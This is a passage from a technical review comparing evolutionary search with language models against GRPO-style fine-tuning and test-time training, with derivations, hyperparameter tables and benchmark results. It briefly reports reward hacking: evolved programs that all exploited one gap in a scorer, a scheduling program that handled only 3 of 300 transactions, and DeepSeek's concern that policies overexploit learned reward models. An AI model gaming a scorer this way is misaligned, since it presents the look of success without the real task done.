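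*CodeEvolve* (2025), another open system, did better than ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve (an open version of AlphaEvolve) on six of nine problems at matched budgets. Rankings like this can depend on how many times each system runs. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three systems 40 times each on five tasks. On Cloudcast, a task of planning low-cost data transfers between cloud regions, EvoX ranked last by the expected score of a single run but first by the best score in 40 runs.

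### What the population remembers and the model does not

Fine-tuning loses diversity because the probabilities of all outputs must sum to one, so making one kind of output more likely makes the others less likely. Suppose a policy writes two kinds of program equally often, and each update multiplies the odds of the kind that currently scores higher by 1.2. After 20 updates the odds are 38 to 1, and after 50 they are about 9,100 to 1. By then the policy has almost stopped writing the second kind, even if a few more improvements would have made it better than the first.

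Evolutionary search keeps the model's weights fixed, so the range of outputs the model can give to a particular prompt never shrinks. The population can hold different kinds of program at once, and restarting from the seed program recovers the full variety of the original model.

Selection still narrows the population. If every child exactly copied one parent, chosen by a tournament of three, and each generation replaced all 128 members, the leader's share would rise from 0.8% to 2%, 7%, 19%, 47%, 85% and finally over 99% in six generations. Variety survives only if the model keeps making children that differ from their parents and score well enough to stay. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) found that standard evolutionary search with a language model systematically lost diversity across many scientific problems. In one run that Oved, Pony and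 colleagues (2026) examined in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, the 69 best distinct programs all exploited the same gap in the scorer. Islands and MAP-Elites slow such takeovers, and a larger population delays them.

Because its weights are fixed, the model also learns nothing between generations. The same model produces the first child and the 4,000th, and only the parents in the prompt are better. If the model tends to call a function that doesn't exist, it will keep doing so unless the parents show it another way. It also keeps no record of failed children, so it can make the same failed change many times.

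After scoring a program, newer systems ask the model why the program did well or badly and include the answer in later prompts as a written memory. Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design*, use written principles as the population. The model mutates and combines principles, then writes a program to test each one. This often improved the search and carried over better to new problems, but a principle can leave out the details of code that made a program good. Other systems train the model during the search.

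### What the method needs

Like other methods that put a request in the prompt, EvoSearch needs a model that follows instructions. FunSearch has a slightly weaker requirement, because a model that has only learned to continue code can complete `priority_v2`.

The scorer has to be automatic and fast. At one minute per evaluation, FunSearch's million samples would take almost two years on one processor and about five days on 150. Few laboratories could run a million assays. Newer systems use fewer evaluations, but even hundreds are a lot when each one is a laboratory experiment.

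A child output must also be able to inherit part of what made its parents good. FAQ answers allow this because a useful sentence stays useful when it is moved to another answer. In Semantle, there is no reason to expect half of "serum" joined to half of "golfing" to be closer to the hidden word than either parent, so the model can only use the parents as hints about the hidden word's meaning.

Specifying the problem takes human work too. An AlphaEvolve user supplies a description, a starting program and an evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding constraints and rewards that led the system to valid solutions. This work can matter more than the search. On one inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and every method that Gideoni and colleagues tested improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni's team reformulated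 the problem, every method it ran reached 0.3482.

### How much of the gain comes from evolution?

The natural control is what this literature calls *repeated sampling*, in which the model writes a new program from scratch each time and the highest-scoring one is the result.

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, spending $20 per problem on each method. Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. The second method showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of their scores, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so the result on any single problem is weak evidence. On the sphere problem, the simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402, far below AlphaEvolve's 593. The results at $20 therefore don't show that all methods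 would perform equally well with AlphaEvolve's budget and expert guidance.

A fair comparison must also count prompt length, because a request to alter earlier programs has to include them, while a request for a new program contains only the task. The October 2026 study by Oved and colleagues measured this in 600 runs with GPT-5 mini, across three evolutionary systems and five tasks. The table gives the best score from evolution divided by the best score from repeated sampling, as a range over the three systems.

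| Task | Tokens per evolved program, relative to a fresh sample | Ratio at equal numbers of programs | Ratio at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn (spreading points in a triangle) | 6.0× | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast | 5.8× | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2× | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Circle packing | 4.6× | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| PRISM (scheduling work for language models) | 4.8× | 1.00 | 1.00 |

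Evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairings of system and task, and was slightly behind in one more. Oved and colleagues call the usual margin "often an accounting artifact", but accounting plays a smaller role in their own figures. Most of the margins were already small, and counting tokens instead of programs lowered the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07. The largest apparent win, a fivefold lead over sampling at scheduling, came from a program that scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. When the scorer required all 300, the ratio was 1.03.

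A longer comparison would probably have favoured evolution more. The comparison stopped at 28 to 48 million tokens, when the pool of fresh samples ran out. By then evolution had used about a fifth of its logged programs and was still improving, while the last doubling of fresh samples improved their best score by less than 4% on every task and not at all on circle packing. A small improvement can also be the entire goal. In the $20 comparison, repeated sampling reached 2.632 on circle packing and ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598, a difference of 0.15%, but only ShinkaEvolve's result beats AlphaEvolve's.

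Heilbronn is the exception in the table because, as Oved and colleagues explain, editing a good program there keeps improving the score for a long time. On the other tasks, a fresh attempt is almost as good as an edit. Equation discovery seems to resemble those other tasks. *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (2026) found that showing the model earlier winners did no better than sampling at a matched budget. It also found that the useful product of the loop was a collection of candidate terms, and that selecting a good set of them worked better than continuing to evolve whole equations.

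Even where building on earlier programs helps, the search may not need a population. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) keep only the best program so far. In each round the model writes 512 edits of that program, and the best edit replaces it if it scores at least as well. On circle packing, this beat repeated sampling with the same number of model outputs, and its score of 2.635983085 was a record among published methods. The record run took 14 rounds, or 7,168 outputs, from a model with 20 billion parameters. On a problem about sums and differences of sets, Hill Sampling and repeated sampling did not differ significantly. Adding mechanisms for diversity and for combining solutions did not help. The results come from three problems with three runs per method, and a search that keeps one program can get stuck where a population would not. Even so, they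 are a reason to require evidence that more complicated systems perform better than this one.

Developers can also reduce the cost of evolution by asking for several different children in one request, so that one long prompt serves them all. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does this and reports better results than its baselines at equal cost. Before building such a system, a user can use a small part of the token budget for fresh samples and the same amount for edits to the best of them. If the edits score no higher, the tokens needed to include parents in the prompt are probably better used for more samples.

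## Fine-tuning with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO)

Unlike evolutionary search, which can run without changing the language model, policy-gradient training updates the model's weights after each batch of scores, so the next batch comes from a different and, ideally, better distribution. The most common version for language models is *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to make a seven-billion-parameter model better at mathematics.

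### The policy gradient

Write $\theta$ for the model's weights. The aim is to raise the expected score, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)$. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The second step uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$ to replace a sum over every possible output, which is too large to compute, with an average over rollouts, which can be estimated from a few samples. The score only multiplies $\nabla \log \pi$, so it doesn't need to be differentiable.

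In this raw form the estimate is very noisy. If two rollouts score 0.90 and 0.92, the update pushes both up almost equally hard, and the useful information, that one beat the other, is a small difference between two large pushes. The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ that doesn't depend on the output. This leaves the average direction unchanged, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = b\,\nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

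With a baseline of 0.91 the two rollouts have advantages of −0.01 and +0.01, and the update raises one and lowers the other.

PPO gets its baseline from a critic, which is usually about as large as the policy. The critic has to predict the final score from every partial output, although only complete outputs are scored. GRPO instead samples several outputs for the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline.

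### The GRPO objective

For a prompt $x$, the policy draws a group of $G$ rollouts $y_1, \dots, y_G$ with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

and every token in the rollout gets the same advantage. Training then maximises

$$\sum_{i} \frac{1}{G\,|y_i|} \sum_{t} \Big[\min\big(w_{i,t} A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, d_{i,t}\Big],$$

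averaged over prompts. Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the rollout and $t$ is a position in it.

The *importance ratio* $w_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ in rollout $i$ under the current weights divided by its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the policy that produced the rollout. The ratio starts at 1 and drifts as training takes several steps on the same batch, and *clipping* limits this drift. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that had probability 0.10 under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ stops contributing to the gradient once its probability rises above 0.12 if the rollout's advantage is positive, or falls below 0.08 if the advantage is negative. Clipping has no effect when training takes only one step per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, because the ratio is still 1 when the gradient is computed.

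The last term is the KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$. For each token,

$$d_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1,$$

where both probabilities are for that token given the ones before it. If training has raised a token from 0.1 to 0.2, the estimate is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19. It is zero when the two policies agree and never negative. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ are easy to mix up: $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ changes with every new batch, while $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ normally stays fixed.

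### One group by hand

Suppose four rollouts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. Their mean is 0.5 and their population standard deviation is 0.3, so their advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. The update makes the last rollout more likely and the other three less likely.

If all four outputs get the same score, whether 0.4 or a perfect score, every deviation is zero and the group gives no signal. Only the KL penalty still acts, pulling the policy back towards the reference model. Software adds a tiny constant to the formula's denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero in this case.

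Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the scores. Four rollouts scoring 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 have a mean of 0.225 and a standard deviation of 0.043, so the best one gets an advantage of 1.73. A 0.3 in this weak group therefore gets a slightly larger advantage than the 1.0 did above. This helps early in a run, when all differences are small, but it means that the advantage does not measure how good an output is in absolute terms.

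### What GRPO removes

GRPO has no critic, but its original version did use a learned reward model. *DeepSeekMath* trained one from its own base model, on data labelled by whether the final answer was correct, and used it to score the rollouts. The iterative version also retrains the reward model during the run, mixing in 10% of older data, because a reward model goes out of date as the policy changes. Summaries often confuse having no critic with having no reward model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), for instance, describes GRPO as a method that does not require an estimated reward model.

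GRPO needs one number per rollout, and that number can come from any source. A test suite, a simulator or an assay can replace the reward model without any other change, so the method is suitable for optimising against black-box scores.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) replaced the learned reward model with rules for reasoning tasks. It checked mathematics answers against the known result, ran programs against test cases, and added a reward of equal weight for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. DeepSeek said it avoided neural reward models here because they are open to *reward hacking*, in which the policy finds outputs that the network scores too highly, and because retraining them takes compute and complicates the pipeline. It trained R1-Zero on these rule-based rewards alone. For the released R1, DeepSeek also trained reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, which no rule can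 check, on 66,000 preference pairs and 106,000 labelled prompts. It used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, having found that longer use may lead to reward hacking.

### Choosing the settings

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, documents in detail a third run, which trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The three runs differ a good deal.

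| Setting | *DeepSeekMath* | *DeepSeek-R1*, first stage | *DAPO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the score | Reward model | Rules | Rules |
| Rollouts per prompt | 64 | 16 | 16 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.000001 |
| KL coefficient | 0.04 | 0.001 | None |
| Updates per batch of rollouts | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Clip range $\varepsilon$ | Has no effect | 10 | 0.2 down, 0.28 up |
| Longest rollout, in tokens | 1,024 | 32,768 | 20,480 |

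Increasing the **group size** gives each update a steadier baseline and a better chance of including a rare success, but it allows fewer updates for the same number of evaluations. With a budget of 500 evaluations on one prompt, groups of 16 allow 31 updates, while groups of 64 allow seven.

Too high a *learning rate* can speed up early progress and then leave the search stuck. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Menet et al.), whose method also trains with a policy gradient, reports this on the FAQ task and attributes it to the model forgetting what it learned in pretraining. A short trial run will therefore tend to favour a rate that is too high for the full run.

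GRPO divides the score by the group's standard deviation but does not divide the KL penalty, so the *KL coefficient* $\beta$ has a different meaning than in the plain objective. In units of the original score, the effective coefficient is $\beta$ times the standard deviation. For example, with $\beta = 0.04$ and a standard deviation of 0.3, it is 0.012. The penalty therefore weakens relative to the score as the scores within a group get closer together, which is when diversity is most at risk.

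Many reasoning projects now omit the KL penalty. One reason is that a rule, unlike a reward model, stays valid for any output. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) also note in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dropping the penalty frees the memory the reference model occupied. *DAPO* drops it because a model that learns long reasoning has to move far from its starting point. *DeepSeek-R1* kept the penalty but replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, which slowed the drift without limiting the total distance. None of these arguments is about search on a single prompt, where the penalty's main use is to delay diversity collapse.

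*Replay* means training on rollouts from earlier batches as well as the newest one. It is appealing when scores are hard to obtain, because old scores can be reused without new evaluations. The importance ratio can correct for the age of these rollouts only if the program stored each token's probability at the time of sampling. If the program instead recomputes those probabilities from the current weights at every pass, the ratio returns to 1 and the clip limit resets, so a rollout that scored well by luck can be reinforced again each time. Even with the original probabilities stored, a limit of 1.2 per token lets a 20-token output become about 38 times as likely. *POETS* (Menet et al.) reports that replay fails for a single policy but helps an ensemble.

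### RLOO and Dr. GRPO

Each rollout's score is part of the average that GRPO subtracts from it, so the baseline depends slightly on the output it judges. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (2024) applied to language models, compares each rollout with the average of the others:

$$A_i^{\mathrm{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\big(r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)\big).$$

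The right-hand side shows that the repair only multiplies every advantage by the same constant. In the worked group, the three rollouts other than the best average 0.33, so the best has an RLOO advantage of 0.67, which is 4/3 of the 0.5 by which it beats the group mean. The four advantages are −0.4, −0.13, −0.13 and 0.67, and their root mean square is 0.4. Dividing by that gives the GRPO values of −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Menet and colleagues state the general result that the standardised RLOO advantage equals the GRPO advantage. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), RLOO and GRPO differ in practice mainly in whether the KL penalty goes into the reward or the loss, and in whether the software clips ratios.

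Liu and colleagues found a more serious fault in the factor $1/|y_i|$. Take two wrong answers with an advantage of −1, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. Each token of the short answer gets a push of −0.01 and each token of the long one −0.001, so training favours longer answers among the wrong ones. Among correct answers it favours shorter ones. Part of the steady growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers, which many had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning, may therefore come from the formula. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked.

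Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and no longer divides by the standard deviation. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it made wrong answers substantially shorter without losing accuracy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends it when answers get longer but accuracy does not improve. The length fault hardly matters in Semantle, where every output is one word, but it could matter for proteins or programs.

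Dividing by the standard deviation gives more relative weight to prompts that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed, which is the case against it, but evenly split prompts still count for more. If one rollout in eight succeeds, the average size of the eight advantages is 0.66, compared with 1 for an even split. Without the division the figures are 0.22 and 0.5, so the division raises the lopsided group's weight from 44% to 66% of the even group's. *What Broke & Why* concludes that the nearly decided prompts dominate the update. This is true of the single successful rollout, which gets an advantage of 2.65 compared with 1 for each success in an even split, but it is misleading for the group because the other seven rollouts get only −0.38 each.

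*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that, for right-or-wrong scores, the standard deviation of a group's scores determines the size of the update. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero.

### DAPO and GSPO

*DAPO* started with plain GRPO and reached 30% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, while DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same base model. *DAPO* closed the gap with changes aimed at specific faults.

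One problem was that the policy became predictable too early. Clipping contributes because it limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, which allows likely tokens to gain more probability than rare ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token at 0.9 can rise to 1, while a token at 0.01 can reach only 0.012 before its gradient stops. *Clip-higher* raises the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and keeps the lower limit at 0.8. If the rare token reaches its limit in every batch, it then needs 16 batches to reach a probability of 0.5, instead of 22.

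*Dynamic sampling* discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong, since these give no signal, and keeps drawing until the batch is full. *DAPO* found that this reached the same accuracy sooner. The extra sampling added little time because a few very long answers already took up most of the generation time. It matters more when scoring is slow or expensive. If each answer has a 1% chance of being right, 85% of groups of 16 contain no right answer, and getting one usable group takes 108 evaluations on average.

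DAPO also averages the loss over all tokens in the group, so a token in a long answer counts as much as one in a short answer. It replaces the sudden penalty for answers that hit the length limit with one that grows over the last 4,096 tokens, because sound reasoning would otherwise be penalised heavily just for reaching the limit.

Ignoring cut-off answers raised accuracy from 30% to 36%. Adding clip-higher then raised it to 38%, the gradual length penalty to 41%, token averaging to 42% and dynamic sampling to 50%. Dynamic sampling's eight-point gain was measured with all the other changes in place, so it might have added more or less on its own.

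GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation) addresses a fault in the importance ratio itself. An importance weight corrects a mismatch between two distributions when it is averaged over many samples, but GRPO has only one sample at each token position. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the result is noise, which builds up over long outputs and can end in a collapse that no earlier checkpoint or new setting will undo. Their replacement is one ratio for the whole rollout, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

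$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}.$$

If three tokens have ratios of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the geometric mean of those ratios is 1.03. GRPO weights the tokens unequally and clips the first, while GSPO gives all three the same weight.

The difference is largest in *mixture-of-experts* models, which process each token with only a few of their many sub-networks. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a single update changed roughly 10% of the sub-networks chosen for the same text, which made token probabilities change abruptly. GRPO trained properly only when the software reused the earlier choices of sub-networks. GSPO didn't need this and improved the model more with the same compute.

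A later paper, *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), casts doubt on this explanation. It removed the sequence-level weight from GSPO, kept the clipping, and got nearly the same learning curves on the same model. This suggests that most of GSPO's benefit comes from clipping whole rollouts. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) adds that a single ratio doesn't show which tokens mattered, and that GSPO often needs tight clip limits, which can slow learning.

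Those limits are worth checking before using GSPO on short outputs. Zheng and colleagues clip at 0.9997 and 1.0004, so a 1,000-token answer can become about 1.5 times as likely before clipping removes its gradient. A 20-token molecule string would reach the limit after becoming less than 1% more likely. This also matters when comparing methods, because the "GRPO" baseline in *POETS* is an improved version that Menet and colleagues credit to Zheng's team.

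Projects from the second half of 2026 have not settled on one variant. *ACLArena* (2026) uses GSPO for every stage of training software agents, and *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) uses it for its stability on mixture-of-experts models. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) builds on DAPO. Mixtures are also common. *AgentMath* (2025) keeps GRPO's advantage but adds clip-higher and drops the KL penalty, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO with correctness as the only reward. For a new project, GRPO with no length division and a raised upper clip is a sensible start. If a mixture-of-experts model becomes unstable, GSPO is the first alternative to try.

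### How a run goes wrong

The clearest warning of diversity collapse is falling *entropy*, the average of $-\log \pi$ over the tokens the policy draws. When entropy is near zero, the next token is almost always predictable. In the first *DAPO* runs, entropy fell quickly and the answers within some groups became nearly identical. The average score can keep rising during collapse, so it gives no warning. In a search, a rising average score, a growing share of duplicate outputs and a flat best-seen score together indicate collapse.

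Rising entropy can also be a bad sign. *DAPO* reports that with GRPO's original averaging, entropy and length grew together as long answers filled up with repetition and gibberish.

GRPO can overfit to early candidates because it calculates each output's advantage relative only to the current group. The best output in a poor first batch is therefore reinforced at full strength, and the next batch contains more outputs like it. The update doesn't account for how few outputs have been tried so far. For this reason, *POETS*, which interprets GRPO as fitting a single implicit reward function, rates GRPO's risk of collapse as high. Running GRPO from several random seeds is an easy way to test for this problem. If each run settles on a different family of outputs with a different final score, the early batches are determining the result.

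A group whose outputs all receive the same score has a standard deviation of zero and provides no training signal, so the training log should include the share of such groups. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that, with groups of eight, hard prompts produced a usable update 2.14 times per run on average and easy prompts 5.26 times. Hard prompts contributed less often because their groups were less likely to contain mixed scores. Normalisation was not the cause, since dividing by the standard deviation gave hard prompts about 17% more weight when they did contribute. A prompt may still be solvable even if all eight attempts fail, which happens 92% of the time at a success rate of 1%.

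Training can also raise a policy's average success rate while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5% of tries before training, and afterwards always solves the first and never the second. Its average success rate has risen from 5% to 50%. But before training it had a 96% chance of solving the second problem at least once in 64 tries, and now it has no chance. This loss can be measured with *Pass@K*, the chance that at least one of $K$ tries succeeds.

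### New ability or sharper sampling?

Researchers disagree about what this training does to a model, and the dispute centres on Pass@K. *DeepSeekMath* measured Pass@K before and after GRPO, along with *Maj@K*, the accuracy of the most common answer among $K$ tries. Only Maj@K rose. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, but had not improved its fundamental capabilities.

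A year later *DeepSeek-R1* made a much stronger claim, that reasoning patterns had emerged through reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model increasingly checked earlier steps and tried alternatives without having been shown how. The run was also far longer than the earlier one, with 10,400 steps, about 5.3 million rollouts and answers of up to 65,536 tokens.

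Liu and colleagues then examined DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero started, and found that it already produced the same kind of self-correction. They also showed how a poor prompt template can inflate the apparent gain from training. Their seven-billion-parameter model averaged 51.4% on five mathematics benchmarks after training. Before training, it scored 26.5% with the template used in training and 38.2% with no template. Almost half of the 25-point gain therefore came from recovering performance that the template had suppressed. With a well-matched template, training on grade-school problems nearly doubled accuracy on much harder ones, which is hard to explain if the training was teaching new mathematics.

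Their experiments with a three-billion-parameter Llama model also suggest that pretraining limits the score a model can reach with GRPO. The corrected version of GRPO raised the model's average from 3.3% to only 6.8%, but the same procedure reached 20.7% after extra pretraining on mathematical text and worked questions.

The evidence for sharpening is good for short runs on small models. It is weaker for runs on the scale of R1-Zero, because a rise in single-try accuracy is compatible with either account, and self-correction in the base model doesn't show that it could have solved the same problems. *DeepSeekMath* suggests that its Pass@K stayed flat because training used only questions from the earlier instruction-tuning data, with simple sampling.

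Repeated sharpening can also reach outputs that the original model would practically never write, even though each step only reweights what the policy can already sample. Suppose a good design needs two independent ideas, each of which appears in one rollout in a thousand, so that both appear together in one in a million. If the score gives credit for the first idea alone, training can make that idea routine, and the pair then appears in one rollout in a thousand. A right-or-wrong score gives no credit for the first idea alone, so it offers no such path. For someone searching for one excellent output, whether the score gives partial credit may matter more than which side of the dispute is right.

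### What GRPO demands

GRPO needs trainable weights and enough memory to train them. With a LoRA adapter, the reference model needs almost no extra memory, because switching the adapter off restores the original model.

GRPO also needs many scored rollouts, so slow scoring stalls the whole run. In *Integrating Performance Tools in Model Reasoning for GPU Kernel Optimization*, Nichols, Parasyris and colleagues (2025) trained a model to speed up GPU programs, which meant compiling and timing real code for each score. They wanted on the order of ten thousand different problems, but existing collections had only hundreds, so they used GPT-4o to write about 4,900 usable ones. They needed this many because they wanted a model that generalises. Searching for one output takes only a single prompt, though it still requires many rollouts.

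Liu and colleagues ran GRPO successfully at 1.5 billion parameters, so Nichols and colleagues' claim that it converges only on models above 34 billion does not hold as a general rule. The starting policy must sometimes succeed, because a model of any size that never samples a rewarded output has nothing to reinforce. Before training, it helps to draw a few hundred rollouts and check that their scores differ. If they don't, a better prompt or a score with partial credit will help more than any variant of the algorithm.

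Instruction following is unnecessary: R1-Zero started from a base model that had only learned to continue text.

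## Training on one problem to find one best output

DeepSeek designed GRPO to produce a model that people would keep using. Someone searching for one excellent output can instead train a model on a single problem, save the best output it produces during training, and then delete the adapter. Researchers call this *test-time training* because the model trains on the problem it has to solve.

When the goal is to find one best output for one problem, it doesn't matter if the model forgets everything else it knew. The prompt can also include an earlier solution for the model to improve. The output may still have to generalise. For example, a program tuned on one chip can be slow on another.

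### Why the average score is the wrong target

Standard policy-gradient training raises the average score, but a search needs the best score found to be high. In the earlier example, training would favour the policy that always scores 0.6 over the one that scores 0.9 one time in ten and 0.2 otherwise. It therefore moves the policy away from the risky outputs that a search depends on.

Maximising the average score also gives too little weight to new records. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a GPU program whose record runtime is 2,000 microseconds. Reducing that to 1,900 might take a breakthrough, but if the score is the inverse of the runtime, it rises by only about 5%.

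Their method, TTT-Discover, replaces the average with an *entropic objective*:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[e^{\beta r(y)}\big].$$

Here $\beta$ controls how strongly high scores count. It is not the KL coefficient of the earlier sections. (The published version omits the factor $1/\beta$, which doesn't affect which policy is best.)

When $\beta$ is close to zero, $e^{\beta r}$ is about $1 + \beta r$, and the objective is close to the average score. When $\beta$ is very large, the objective depends almost entirely on the best output. If that output scores $r_{\max}$ and has probability $p$, the objective is about $r_{\max} + (\log p)/\beta$, which tends to $r_{\max}$. Of the two policies above, the safe one still has the higher objective at $\beta = 5$, by 0.60 to 0.49, but the risky one has the higher objective at $\beta = 10$, by 0.67 to 0.60. The infinite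 limit is not a useful target because it gives the same value to every policy that can produce the best output, however rarely.

### Setting β with a KL budget

Training on this objective is ordinary policy-gradient training with different advantages. Each rollout gets a share of the total weight proportional to $e^{\beta r}$. The group in the GRPO example has scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. With $\beta = 5$, the exponentials are 2.7, 7.4, 7.4 and 148.4, so the best output gets 148.4 out of 165.9, or about 89% of the weight.

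A fixed $\beta$ is hard to choose. Early in a run, a large value lets a few lucky rollouts decide each update. Later, when the scores differ by thousandths, the same value gives them nearly equal shares and the advantages vanish. TTT-Discover therefore sets $\beta$ separately for each group, by requiring the KL divergence between the shares $q_i$ and equal shares to be $\ln 2$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} q_i \log(G q_i) = \ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

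The budget is the divergence that would result from ignoring half the group and weighting the other half equally. In the example, $\beta = 5$ gives a divergence of 0.94, which exceeds the budget. A bisection search lowers $\beta$ to about 3.9, and the best output's share of the weight falls to 81%. In a group of 64, the size TTT-Discover uses, the budget limits any single rollout to about 31% of the weight.

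Under the entropic objective, a rollout's advantage is its exponentiated score divided by the average exponentiated score of the other rollouts, minus 1. At $\beta = 3.9$, the best output gets an advantage of about 11.5, the two outputs that scored 0.4 get −0.74 each, and the one that scored 0.2 gets −0.89. The entropic objective therefore pushes the three weaker outputs down by similar amounts, whereas GRPO pushes the 0.2 output down three times as hard as the 0.4 outputs.

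The budget makes the advantages independent of the scale of the scores, since $\beta$ grows as the differences shrink. With a noisy assay, this would amplify measurement error as much as real progress. If more than half the group ties for the best score, no value of $\beta$ reaches the budget, so an implementation needs an upper limit on $\beta$.

### Choosing which solution to build on

TTT-Discover keeps an archive of up to 1,000 solutions and puts one of them in the prompt for each group of rollouts. It chooses with a version of PUCT, a rule from the game-playing program AlphaZero, which gives solution $s$ the priority

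$$Q(s) + c\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}.$$

$Q(s)$ is the best score among the solutions the model has made directly from $s$, or the score of $s$ itself if the program hasn't expanded $s$ yet. AlphaZero uses an average instead, but only the best result matters in this search. $P(s)$ is higher for solutions that rank higher in the archive, $T$ counts all expansions so far, $n(s)$ counts expansions of $s$ and its descendants, and $c$ is 1. The bracketed term is the range of scores in the archive.

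Suppose that after 48 expansions the archive holds 100 solutions scoring between 0 and 0.90. The program has expanded the top solution's line six times without beating 0.90, so that solution's priority is 0.90 + 0.02 = 0.92. An untried solution that scores 0.83 and ranks below twenty others has priority 0.83 + 0.10 = 0.93, so it goes first. The program also never puts a solution in the same batch as its ancestor or descendant, which spreads the eight groups over different lines.

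### What TTT-Discover achieved, and at what cost

Each run trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for 50 steps. Every step used 512 rollouts in eight groups and made one update. That comes to 25,600 evaluations and about 410 million generated tokens per problem, at a cost of around $500. The natural baseline, which these studies call *best-of-N*, is repeated sampling from the untrained model with the same budget.

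| Task | Best human | Best earlier AI | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum-overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul GPU program on an H100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
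| AtCoder programming contest, geometry (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder programming contest, scheduling (higher) | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from single-cell gene data (higher) | 0.64 | none | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Most of these were records in January 2026. The method tied the best known circle packing, fell short on the second inequality and did not beat the best human on another GPU task, MLA-Decode. The geometry program was developed from another AI system's entry that would have placed fifth, and the noise-removal program started from MAGIC, an established method.

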